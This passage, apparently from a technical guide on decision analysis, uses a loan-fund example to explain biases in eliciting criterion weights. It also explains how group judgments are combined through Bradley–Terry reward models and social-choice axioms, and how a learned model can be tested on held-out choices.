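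A person can also change her answer while following the same rule. A manager who wants both districts to get loans may pick the northern applicant on Monday and the southern one on Friday, because Monday's loan went to the northern district. Flanigan and Si note that such concerns about the whole rule can look like inconsistency when the analyst records only individual choices. When an answer changes, the analyst should therefore show the manager both answers and ask whether one was a mistake, whether she has changed her mind, whether the applicants seem about equally good to her, or whether something not recorded in the table was different.

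The number of repeated questions also matters. If the manager changes her answer to hard pairs 20% of the time, she has a 26% chance of giving the same answers to six such pairs and appearing perfectly stable. With 20 pairs, that chance falls to about 1%. The loan fund should spread the repeats over several days, change the order of the applicants, and choose mainly pairs near the cut-off, where a changed answer could change who gets a loan.

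## Known biases in elicited preferences and how to reduce them

Repeating a question shows how much a person's answers vary by chance, but it doesn't reveal a bias that pushes the answers in the same direction every time. To find a bias, an analyst has to ask about the same preference in a different way and check whether the answers agree.

Decision analysts have run many tests of this kind, but most used students and hypothetical decisions, according to *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018). A 2015 review covers 30 biases and ideas for reducing them, but there has been very little work on reducing biases in practice, according to *System debiasing*, a set of slides from Aalto University.

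### Weights that don't follow the range

In a weighted sum, a criterion's weight should increase or decrease with the length of its range. Suppose the loan fund stops considering anyone with a repayment probability below 80%. C and E drop out, and the repayment range shrinks from 60–100% to 80–100%. The range is half as long as before, so the weight on repayment should halve from 0.5 to 0.25. The other weights are still 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing all three by their total gives 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. B still comes first, followed by D and A.

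When an attribute's range changes, people asked for new weights usually adjust them too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber showed this in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). Their index is 0 if people ignore the new range and 1 if they adjust fully. It averaged 0.34 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, according to Monat (2009) in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*.

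The size of the error depends on the type of question. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Monat reports an index of 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions, in which a person changes one value until two alternatives seem equally good.

The table applies these figures to the fund. The manager has to cut repayment's weight relative to the other two, and the table treats the index as the share of that cut the manager makes.

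| Method | Adjustment | Repayment | Hardship | Waiting | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A, D, B |
| Direct ratings | 12% | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 | A, D, B |
| Von Nitzsch and Weber's average | 34% | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.22 | A, D, B |
| Swing weighting | 62% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.24 | A, D, B |
| Trade-offs (highest figure) | 78% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.25 | A, D, B |
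| Full adjustment | 100% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | B, D, A |

B comes first only if the manager makes more than 88% of the required adjustment, and none of these methods achieved that much. However, the three applicants are unusually close, and Monat accepts that incomplete adjustment often doesn't change the final choice.

AHP weights are especially likely to respond too little to attribute ranges, because AHP questions usually don't mention them. Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, tried a bottom-up version of AHP, in which people start with the lower levels of the hierarchy. Its weights still responded significantly less to the range than swing or trade-off weights did.

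The simplest remedy is to keep the original range. If the fund still measures repayment over 60–100%, nobody has to adjust anything when C and E are removed. Monat recommends such wide fixed ranges, which he calls global scales, combined with ordinary ratings of importance. He asked 42 students and staff to choose among three cars whose prices differed by less than 1%. Six people's weights put a Cavalier above a Saturn when he used swing weights and ranges taken from the three cars, but nobody's did when he used global scales.

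Monat counts those six results as errors, but the Saturn cost $100 more and was better by only one mile per gallon and one style point, so a careful buyer could prefer the Cavalier. His remedy also solves only part of the problem, because participants set their own ranges, and the price they considered very poor varied from $22,000 to $60,000. Two people who gave price the same importance could therefore have put very different values on a dollar. The loan fund should use fixed ranges and state them in the question.

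Inferring weights may reduce bias too. Von Nitzsch and Weber found a smaller bias with a regression procedure than with direct ratio judgments. Reward models and UTA also infer weights, so they may share this advantage, but the experiment tested neither.

### Splitting a criterion into parts

Describing a criterion in more detail tends to increase its weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the same three objectives, broken down into three, four, five or six attributes, and found that people gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. The effect appeared with several techniques but was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived weights from judgments of whole alternatives. All five experiments that Marttunen and colleagues found on this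 splitting bias reported differences between split and unsplit weights.

One explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Jacobi and Hobbs build on this idea in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007). Suppose the manager's considered weights are 0.5, 0.3 for hardship, and 0.2, but she moves only halfway from equal weights towards them. She gives hardship (0.333 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.317. If the analyst splits hardship into rent arrears and low income, each worth 0.15 to her, there are now four attributes and the equal weight is 0.25. She gives each part (0.25 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.20, so hardship's total rises to 0.40, although her view of it hasn't changed.

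Jacobi and Hobbs's model estimates and corrects such biases. In this example, an analyst who knew that she moved halfway could recover 0.15 by doubling her answer and subtracting 0.25. In practice the analyst has to estimate how far she moved, which requires answers from more than one version of the list.

Splitting a criterion can also lower its total weight. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports changes in both directions, and suggests that people's answers mainly reflect how they rank the criteria. Suppose the manager gives three criteria 3, 2 and 1 points in order of importance. Hardship, ranked second, gets a third of the total. If hardship is split in two, she gives the four criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If the two parts of hardship rank second and third, they get half the points between them. If they rank third and fourth, below waiting,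 they get 30%.

People may give a criterion more total weight when it is split into more parts. Warning people about this bias helps some of them. In one experiment about regulating a lake and river system, most students avoided it after instruction and training, but nearly all the local residents still showed it. An analyst can instead test for the bias by showing half of a group the criterion split into parts and the other half the same criterion unsplit. If its total weight differs between the halves, the layout has affected the answers.

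### Hierarchies with uneven branches

Many analysts group criteria into a hierarchy and ask people to weight the main branches first. Adding detail to a branch then lowers the weight of each criterion in it, because the branch's weight is divided among more parts. Suppose the fund groups hardship and waiting under "need" and keeps repayment as a separate branch. A manager who splits the weight equally at each level gives repayment 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. If she had weighted all three equally in one list, each would have received 0.33.

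Marttunen and colleagues looked for this pattern in 61 environmental and energy applications of MCDA, which contained 230 sets of weights. Only five of the hierarchies had branches of equal size. They compared the smallest branch with the largest in 103 sets of weights from 23 uneven hierarchies. In 71% of the sets, the criteria in the smallest branch had a higher average weight. In 32%, the ratio of the average weights was within 30% of the ratio of the branch sizes, as we would expect if people had given both branches about the same total weight.

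They also looked at 20 sets in which the most important single criterion was outside the branch with the highest weight. In 17 of them, that criterion was in the smallest branch.

These figures don't prove that the hierarchy caused the weights. Analysts may leave a broad concern such as cost undivided but split environmental damage into many narrow measures, so that each criterion in the smaller branch really does matter more. Cost was an undivided main branch in 13 of the applications. Several of the 103 sets of weights also came from the same application, so the sets are not independent.

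Labels may affect the weights of branches too. Environmental objectives received an average weight of 0.38, and economic ones 0.22 in the same applications. People may care more about the environment, or they may think it more socially acceptable to say they do. Marttunen and colleagues also describe a 1987 experiment on pollution in which people gave too much weight to emissions, an indirect measure, relative to the illness that emissions cause. The fund's manager might similarly give too much weight to weeks waited if she cares about waiting only because people's debts grow while they wait.

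To reduce these effects, an analyst can keep the branches similar in size and compare the resulting weights with those from a flat list. Some analysts have hidden the lower-level criteria until people had weighted the main ones. This stops people from counting the parts, but they then have to judge a label such as "need" without knowing exactly what it covers.

### Equal weights and starting points

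People may also spread weight too evenly across criteria, which researchers call equalizing bias. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested five methods on 146 university students who were choosing a form of public transport. AHP and the best-worst method showed less of this bias than swing weighting, point allocation (dividing a fixed number of points among the criteria) or SMART (rating the criteria, starting with 10 points for the least important). In the best-worst method, a person compares the most important criterion with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important. Arranging the criteria in a hierarchy reduced the bias in all five methods, but the environmental applications suggest that a hierarchy can introduce a different bias.

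Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence of equalizing in practice. In the 96 sets of weights they examined, the lowest main weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the sets were close to equal. These results rule out a general habit of giving equal weights, but people could still report weights that are closer together than their considered ones, such as 0.43 and 0.15 instead of 0.6 and 0.1.

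Group averages are poor evidence of whether individuals weight attributes equally. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that averages tend towards equal weights even when individuals' answers don't. If one manager gives three attributes weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the averages are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35.

Anchoring is a related bias in which people stay too close to the first number they see. SMART starts by giving 10 points to the least important criterion, while swing weighting starts by giving 100 points to the improvement that matters most. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) compared both with the best-worst method, again using 146 students and a choice of transport. The table shows the average weights of the 84 students who named the same most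 and least important criteria under all three methods.

| Importance of criterion | SMART | Swing | Best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.425 | 0.367 | 0.555 |
| Second | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.240 |
| Third | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.144 |
| Least important | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.061 |

The elicitation method changes the weights. The most important criterion counts about three times as much as the least important one with swing weighting, and about nine times as much with best-worst. An even bigger concern may be that the 62 students missing from the table didn't name the same most and least important criteria each time.

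Rezaei and colleagues argue that the best-worst method is less biased because its two reference points bias judgments in opposite directions. In an earlier experiment with known answers, SMART and swing weighting both overstated small quantities and understated large ones, which fits this argument. But nobody knows the students' true weights for transport, so best-worst could be overstating the most important criterion. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more research.

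Trade-off questions can also create anchors. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people about choosing an apartment. The weights depended on whether each trade-off involved the most important criterion or the least important one. Using both kinds of trade-off reduced the bias. An analyst with time for only a few questions could use a similar check, starting once from the most important criterion and once from the least important, and ask the manager about any large gap between the results.

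### Choosing, matching and the order of steps

People may weight the same criteria differently when they choose between two cases than when they adjust a number to make the cases equally good, which psychologists call matching. The most important criterion tends to count for more in choices than in matching, a pattern that Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described in 1988 as the prominence effect.

Suppose the analyst asks what repayment probability would make A as good as B. If the manager follows the fund's original weights, she will say 96.8%. A's actual probability is 95%, so her answer implies that B is better. If the analyst instead asks her to choose between them, she may still pick A, because repayment matters most to her and A is clearly better on it. A reward model fitted to her choices would then give repayment more weight than her matching answers support.

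Choice questions resemble the fund's actual work, but matching questions make the manager consider how large each difference is, so neither answer is automatically right. An analyst can use both kinds of question for a few pairs and ask the manager to explain any conflict between her answers.

In Fischer's experiments, trade-off judgments gave the most important criterion more weight than direct ratings or swing weighting did. This confirms that the form of the question affects the top criterion's weight, but Fischer did not compare these weights with choices. The result also means that trade-off judgments, which responded best to changes in range, had a bias of their own.

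The order of the steps can also affect the result, which Lahtinen and Hämäläinen have studied as path dependence, including in a method called even swaps. To compare A and B, the manager might first change A's waiting time to match B's and lower A's repayment probability to compensate. She would then do the same for hardship, so that only repayment differed. If she consistently lowers A's repayment probability too little, each swap adds to the error in A's favour, and a different sequence of swaps could produce a different winner.

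Rezaei and colleagues mention remedies that Lahtinen and others developed in 2020 for biases in even swaps. One adds an imaginary reference alternative, another adds an extra criterion to use as a measuring stick, and a third rotates the reference point. They are meant to stop errors from building up in favour of one alternative.

Sun and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment on production scheduling in which one interactive method moved step by step from a fixed starting solution, and that starting point significantly affected the result. The effect did not appear when people could explore the solutions freely. Active learning could also create path dependence in a reward model, because early answers determine which pairs people see later. An easy way to check is to start a second set of questions from a different pair.

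### Biases in choices between cases

Comparisons between pairs of applicants are also open to biases that have little to do with weights, such as a tendency to pick whichever applicant appears first or on the left. If the fund lists applicants in the order they joined the queue, the person who has waited longer always comes first, and this habit will look like a preference for applicants who have waited longer. An analyst should shuffle the applicants and the columns, as in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, and record each order so that the model can include an intercept for position.

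A decoy is an option that makes a similar but better option look more attractive. Applicant F is worse than E on every criterion, so seeing F in a list might make E look better next to B. A single pair includes no third option to act as a decoy, which is an advantage over asking the manager to rank a list for UTA. F could still affect the manager's next answer if the manager has just compared E with F.

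Framing, or how the same facts are worded, can affect people's answers. "A 75% chance of repaying" and "a 25% chance of default" are the same forecast, but the second may make E look riskier. The fund can show both figures, or vary the wording at random and check whether the weight on repayment changes. Feedback may also influence answers. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which judgments about kidney patients varied with the nature and source of the feedback people received. The manager therefore shouldn't see the model's prediction before she answers.

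The layout of the table can also affect choices. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) showed people gambles in tables, with real money at stake. Splitting one event into two made people about 19.5 percentage points more likely to choose the option that did better in that event. These were choices between gambles, so the figure may not apply to splitting criteria. But the result suggests that showing rent arrears and low income in separate columns could affect choices between applicants, even though nobody states a weight.

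People can also save effort by comparing options on only one column. A manager who ignored hardship and waiting, and always picked the applicant with the higher repayment probability, would agree with the weighted sum under the fund's original weights on seven of the ten possible pairs. The analyst can test for this shortcut with the other three pairs (B and D, B and A, D and A), in which the weighted sum favours the applicant with the lower repayment probability. If the manager picks the applicant with the higher probability in all three, the analyst can ask whether she means to let repayment decide everything.

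Tired people may use such shortcuts more often, which could be one reason some participants in the follow-up kidney study relied on fewer features in later sessions. Short sessions and randomly ordered questions at least prevent fatigue from affecting one type of pair more than another.

Hypothetical stakes may have a similar effect. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study typically took five to seven seconds to decide which of two imaginary patients, each described by five features, should get a kidney. A hospital committee would presumably take longer. The fund can use real past applicants, with names removed, and tell staff that their answers will affect future loans. It can then compare a few survey answers with decisions the same staff made on real cases.

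### Language models as substitute respondents

Some researchers have begun to ask language models for preferences, because models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested this on two healthcare problems. In one, they told two versions of Qwen3.5 to act as a patient, a physician or an operations manager. Each chose between ways of running an emergency department that differed in waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit.

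Boresta and colleagues gave the models 31 test pairs in both orders. A respondent who always chose the same option in both orders would pick the one shown first exactly half the time. The study also included five pairs, again in both orders, in which one option was better on both measures.

| Model and role | Chose first option | Same choice in both orders | Chose the clearly better option |
|---|---|---|---|
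| 9B, patient | 87% | 26% | 7 of 10 |
| 9B, physician | 90% | 19% | 9 of 10 |
| 9B, operations | 85% | 23% | 8 of 10 |
| 27B, patient | 82% | 35% | 10 of 10 |
| 27B, physician | 82% | 29% | 10 of 10 |
| 27B, operations | 69% | 61% | 10 of 10 |

The smaller model chose a clearly worse option six times, always when the better one came second. The larger model never did, but when the options involved a trade-off, their order still strongly affected its choices. Questions with a clearly better option are therefore not enough to show that a model's preferences are reliable.

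Boresta and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry-type model with an extra term for position. Including waiting time and opening hours clearly improved predictions in only two of the six cases, the larger model's patient and operations roles. For the smaller model, always predicting "first option" was as accurate as using the data.

A position effect of this size would outweigh the difference between the options in most of the loan fund's comparisons. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, B leads D by 0.15 in log-odds. A respondent who otherwise picks the first option 82% of the time adds about 1.54 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The probability of choosing B is then 84% if B comes first and 20% if B comes second. Asking in both orders lets the analyst detect and estimate the effect, but it can't create a preference that the model doesn't have.

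In the second problem, the models rated the importance of waiting time, idle time and overtime at an outpatient clinic. Before discussion, all 12 combinations of role and clinic condition showed the expected differences between roles. After the models exchanged scores for three rounds, only three combinations still showed these differences, and in six the differences had reversed. When the models also exchanged arguments, one combination still showed the expected differences and three showed reversed ones. Averaging the scores without discussion preserved the expected differences in all 12. Discussion between models can therefore erase the differences that the roles were meant to represent.

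Both models were small enough to run locally, and the researchers had switched off their reasoning mode, so larger models, or the same models with reasoning on, might do better. The study also had no human answers to compare with. Even if a model gave the same answers in every order, its weights could differ from those of the fund's staff, so they can't replace the staff's weights. A model could be useful for testing a questionnaire before people see it.

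### How the biases affect the four methods

Pairwise choice between cases avoids the biases that come from stating weights, because the manager has no starting score to anchor on, no points to spread evenly and no hierarchy to divide. Like the other methods, it is still subject to framing, fatigue and hypothetical stakes, and probably to weaker forms of splitting bias and range insensitivity. It also adds position effects and gives people more opportunity to decide based on a single column. The prominence effect is also likely to be stronger in choices than in methods that ask for exact trade-offs.

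Fitting the reward model can reintroduce splitting bias even if the manager's choices were unbiased. The penalty on large weights is often the sum of their squares, so a weight of h on hardship adds h² to it. If the table contains two identical hardship columns, a weight of h/2 on each gives the same predictions but adds only h²/2. The penalty therefore shrinks the total weight on hardship less than the weights on other criteria. Combining overlapping columns before fitting prevents this.

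None of these studies compares all four methods on the same people and the same decision. In the table, † marks an entry inferred from how the method's questions work or from evidence on a similar method, because no direct comparison exists.

| Bias | Reward model (pairwise choices) | UTA (ranked examples) | AHP (ratios between criteria) | Outranking (votes and thresholds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
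| Range insensitivity | Probably weaker † | Probably weaker † | Stronger than in swing weighting | Little effect on votes in ELECTRE † |
| Splitting | Probably weaker † | Probably weaker † | Likely † | Likely † |
| Uneven hierarchy | Avoided if people see no hierarchy † | Avoided if people see no hierarchy † | Likely † | Likely if weights come from a hierarchy † |
| Equalizing | Avoided in its usual form † | Avoided in its usual form † | Weaker than in swing weighting | Unknown † |
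| Anchoring on a number | Avoided † | Avoided † | Unknown † | Possible when setting ratios and thresholds † |
| Prominence | Likely † | Likely † | Unknown † | Unknown † |
| Path dependence | Possible with active learning † | Possible in interactive use † | Possible † | Possible when adjusting thresholds † |
| Position of options | Added; strong in two language models | Possible in lists † | Possible † | Possible when sorting examples † |
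| Decoys | Avoided within a pair † | Possible in lists † | Avoided when comparing criteria † | Possible when sorting examples † |
| One-column shortcuts | Added † | Possible † | Less likely, since people compare every pair of criteria † | Possible when sorting examples † |
| Framing, fatigue and hypothetical stakes | Shared † | Shared † | Shared † | Shared † |

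## Combining the judgments of several people

So far, one manager has answered nearly all of the loan fund's questions. Suppose five caseworkers answer instead. Three care most about repayment and rank the applicants A, B, C. The other two care more about hardship and rank them B, C, A. For simplicity, everyone within a group has the same weights.

| Caseworkers | Repayment | Hardship | Waiting | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
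|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.673 | 0.540 | 0.385 |
| Two | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.436 | 0.590 | 0.553 |

The fund has one loan to give and several ways to combine these views.

| Method | Who gets the loan |
|---|---|
| Pool all the choices and fit one Bradley–Terry model | B |
| Fit one model per person and average the weights | A (0.578 to 0.560) |
| Average AHP judgments geometrically | A (0.581 to 0.559) |
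| Average the weights, with each group counting equally | B (0.565 to 0.554) |
| Vote on each pair | A (by three votes to two) |
| Discuss until everyone agrees | Depends on the discussion |

All five caseworkers are consistent and nobody has made a mistake, so the choice of method decides who gets the loan.

AHP uses the geometric mean because the ordinary average can give contradictory results. If one caseworker rates repayment over hardship at 4 and another rates it at 1/4, the ordinary average is 2.125. The average for hardship over repayment is also 2.125, so each criterion would be about twice as important as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, which makes the two criteria equally important. Averaging can also hide inconsistency. If one person's answers form a cycle and a colleague's form the opposite cycle, every geometric mean is 1 and the group's consistency ratio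 is zero, which indicates perfect consistency. The analyst should therefore check each person's answers before combining them.

### What pooling does

If each caseworker compares every pair, A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But B has seven wins in total, A has six and C has two, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 15 choices ranks B first, A second and C third. The model gives B a 58% chance of beating A, although only 40% of the caseworkers chose B over A.

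The reason lies in how maximum likelihood works. At the best fit, the number of wins the model expects for each applicant equals the number that applicant actually had:

wins(i) = Σ n σ(s(i) − s(j)),

where n is the number of times people compared each pair and the sum runs over the other applicants j. The right-hand side increases with s(i), so an applicant with more wins must have a higher score. Ranking by total wins is the Borda count, named after the 18th-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the Borda ranking still results when the data leave out something that affected people's answers, such as who gave them. Both results assume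 balanced comparisons and a separate score for each alternative.

Putting B first is defensible because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majority support. Critics reply that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones.

The result also depends on who else applies, which is harder to defend. Without C, A would win by 3 to 2. If someone almost identical to A applies, and everyone ranks that person just below A, A's total rises to 11 and B's only to 9, so A gets the loan. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to alternatives with many near-duplicates, but the analyst must decide how similar two applicants have to be to count as near-duplicates.

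Pooled choices also don't show how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American grants for low-income students. The developer trains the chatbot on everyone's choices, so it mentions the grants less often. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of alternatives by average benefit from pooled choices, even with unlimited data. Pooling does recover it in some cases, such as when people's disagreements vary in the same way for every alternative.

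A loan fund can avoid part of this problem by recording who gave each answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person isn't enough to tell an indifferent group from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person are enough under some assumptions about how people choose.

### Fairness conditions that standard fitting breaks

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, tests voting rules against conditions a fair rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these conditions to reward models. *Pareto optimality*, or unanimity, requires the model to rank a above b whenever everyone does. *Pairwise majority consistency* applies when a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and requires the model to produce that ranking if it can.

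The fund's pooled model violates the second condition, because it ranks the alternatives B, A, C while the majority ranking is A, B, C. It satisfies the first, as Bradley–Terry always does when each alternative has its own score and the comparisons are balanced. But a fund that expects new applicants needs a formula based on criteria. Ge and colleagues prove that a weighted sum fitted to pooled choices can violate both conditions, even when every voter's own ranking follows a weighted sum. Many other common fitting methods also fail.

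The proof uses three alternatives and a near-copy of each. Everyone prefers one of the copies to its original, but the fitted rule ranks the original higher. This happens because one set of weights has to fit every comparison, and the large differences that people disagree about affect the fit much more than the tiny difference they agree on.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can still fail with more flexible formulas, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. In the polynomial example, two voters care only about the first criterion and one cares only about the second. The alternatives that do well on one criterion do badly on the other, and the fitted score falls when either criterion improves, so it ranks an alternative below another that is worse on both.

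Forbidding negative weights, as the fund already does, prevents that failure in a weighted sum, but it doesn't protect unanimous preferences that involve a trade-off. Fitting one weighted sum per person and averaging the weights protects those too. If every caseworker's weights put a ahead of b, the average weights do as well, because a's lead under them is the average of its leads under each caseworker's weights. The analyst should rescale each person's weights to the same total before averaging them.

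Averaging can still overrule a majority. If the three caseworkers' weights were 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, they would still rank the applicants A, B, C, but their average would put B ahead of A by 0.566 to 0.538. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the fund wants strong minority views to count for more than weak majority ones.

Ge and colleagues offer a rule that meets both conditions. It first counts how many others each alternative beats by majority vote, which gives A two, B one and C none. It then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the alternatives that some weighted sum could put there without overriding a unanimous preference, and it chooses the one with the highest count.

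That rule assumes that each person's ranking follows a weighted sum. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops this assumption by letting each alternative's score depart from the weighted sum, and uses a linear programme to keep the departures small. The departures can't carry over to new applicants, so only the weights are usable in practice. On a real dataset that recorded who gave each answer, those weights broke the two conditions 16% less often than ordinary Bradley–Terry weights did. Violations therefore do occur with real data, and this method removed only a minority of them.

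Better-chosen questions may also help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a fitted weighted sum respects unanimity, under some further assumptions, if the differences between alternatives are all equally large and point evenly in every direction. Real applicants won't meet this condition. An analyst can get closer to it with invented pairs, but the model's ranking can still contradict the majority's preference.

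### Giving each view its share

All of these rules choose one winner, so two of the five caseworkers may never get their way. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lottery in which each applicant's chance roughly matches the share of people who rank that applicant first. The method needs only the pooled comparisons. Anyone who ranks A first must prefer A to every other applicant, so the share of people who rank A first can't exceed A's lowest share of the vote against any other applicant. Each applicant's chance in the lottery is this limit divided by the sum of all the applicants' limits.

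| Applicant | Lowest share in any pair | Chance of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60% |
| B | 0.4 | 40% |
| C | 0 | 0% |

Here each alternative's chance equals the share of caseworkers who rank it first. With more alternatives, the match is usually less exact, because pairwise data don't fully determine how many people rank each one first.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The method gave every film a probability of being chosen that was at least 49% of its share of first choices. People preferred the method's choice to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the Borda winner. No rule can entirely avoid this conflict between proportionality and popularity, because a proportional rule must sometimes pass over an alternative that beats each of the others by majority vote.

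*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) applied a similar idea to patients described by age, drinking and history of cancer. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An earlier study, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), pooled survey answers into one set of Bradley–Terry scores and used the scores to choose among the matchings that served the most patients. Freedman estimated how weights varied among the 289 respondents and drew a new set of weights at random for each patient–donor pair that joined. In simulations, both methods matched about 62% of patients. With pooled scores, the type of patient respondents favored most was almost always matched, while the random draws spread kidneys more widely.

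Recipients also ranked higher on average under the random draws, at 3.24 out of eight types compared with 3.66 for the pooled scores. This comparison is less informative because it ranked recipients by the same randomly drawn weights that the new method was designed to satisfy.

A lottery may be hard to justify to an applicant who loses a loan by chance. If the fund makes many loans, it could reserve two in every five for the hardship group's first choices, which would give each group its share of the decisions without a lottery.

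### Strategic answers

People who know how the fund combines answers may exaggerate. Under pooling, if two of the three caseworkers who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from seven to five and A would win with six. Averaged weights are even easier to manipulate, because one person can change the result. If one of the two hardship-minded caseworkers claimed that only hardship matters, B would overtake A by 0.582 to 0.531. Taking the median of each weight would prevent this, but here the medians are the majority's weights.

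The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every reasonable voting rule is open to some manipulation. Kim and colleagues limit the effect of manipulation with a lottery in which a group that makes up a share w of the people can never raise its favourite's chance of being chosen above (1 + w)/2.

*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) criticises the American transplant network's use of AHP surveys, which are open to anyone. Staff at small rural hospitals gain if organs travel further, and staff at urban hospitals lose, so both have a reason to misstate how much distance should matter. Patients and families have a reason to overstate the importance of any criterion that would move them up the list. Hospitals may also lobby over which criteria to include, for instance by favouring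 one-year over five-year survival if it makes their results look better.

Their most specific example is a tentative heart survey that gave a weight of 13.9% to having been a living donor, for example of a kidney. They argue that the weight should apparently be zero for a fixed group of patients, but acknowledge that a positive weight could increase the supply of organs by encouraging people to donate.

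The 13.9% doesn't show that anyone answered dishonestly, since respondents may sincerely believe that people who donated an organ deserve priority when they need one. The paper establishes that respondents have incentives to misreport, but doesn't measure how many do. An organisation could look for signs of misreporting by comparing the weights of groups with opposing interests. A difference would still be ambiguous, because rural doctors, for example, may also know more about how distance affects their patients.

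Anagnostides and colleagues also recommend outcome questions. Such questions make it harder for respondents to see which answer would help their own hospital, but a respondent who wants more organs for rural patients can still overstate the importance of rural access.

### Who should be asked

Different people are qualified to answer different questions. Caseworkers know which debts lead to eviction, and former borrowers know what waiting was like. Neither group has special authority over whether the charity should accept more defaults to reach people in greater hardship. That decision belongs to the trustees, who may want to hear from donors and the public first.

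Freedman notes that the kidney survey's respondents, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, did not represent American society. Even a representative sample would lack medical knowledge, so Freedman suggests giving extra weight to doctors, policymakers and exchange participants, or letting experts correct the results. At the time, a committee set the American exchange's priorities with little outside input. Expert correction could likewise limit the public's influence unless the experts have to say whether they are correcting a factual mistake or overruling the respondents' values.

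Pooling everyone's answers can also give some people more influence than others without anyone noticing. If ten caseworkers answer 100 questions each and ten former borrowers answer 20 each, the caseworkers supply 83% of the data. Fitting one model per person gives everyone an equal say. Weighting groups equally protects a small group, but someone has to define the groups. In the opening example, switching from equal weight per person to equal weight per group was enough to give the loan to B.

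### What averaging hides

An average weight of 0.5 on repayment could come from five people who agree or from a group split between 0.2 and 0.8. The fund should therefore publish the spread along with the average, as the heart transplant study did.

A model can detect some disagreement even when nobody has recorded who gave each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a range of scores to each alternative instead of a single number. They tested this on chatbot data in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they fitted the two sets separately, the recorded features explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they pooled the sets without labeling them, the features explained 53%.

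The fund knows which caseworker made each judgment, so it can keep five separate models and see where they conflict. All five caseworkers prefer B to C, so they only need to discuss A against B and A against C, where they disagree about how far good repayment prospects should make up for low hardship. If they also state their priorities directly, as Flanigan and Si propose, they can debate a principle instead of a particular applicant.

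Discussion may change people's minds for good reasons, or the most senior person may press the others until they give in. Each caseworker should therefore answer privately before and after the meeting. If the caseworkers still disagree, the trustees can choose a rule for combining the answers before anyone sees which applicant it favours.

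## Testing a learned model before it makes decisions

Once the loan fund has settled on a set of weights, it can check them against judgments it did not use to fit them. It needs several kinds of test, because a model can predict choices well and still rank the wrong person first.

### Held-out choices

Suppose the fund's model predicts 8 of the manager's 10 held-out answers. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 44% to 97%, and guessing by coin flip would get at least 8 right about once in 18 attempts. With 80 of 100 correct, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. The heart transplant study held out ten answers per person, which is enough to judge the method across the panel but too few to judge one respondent's weights.

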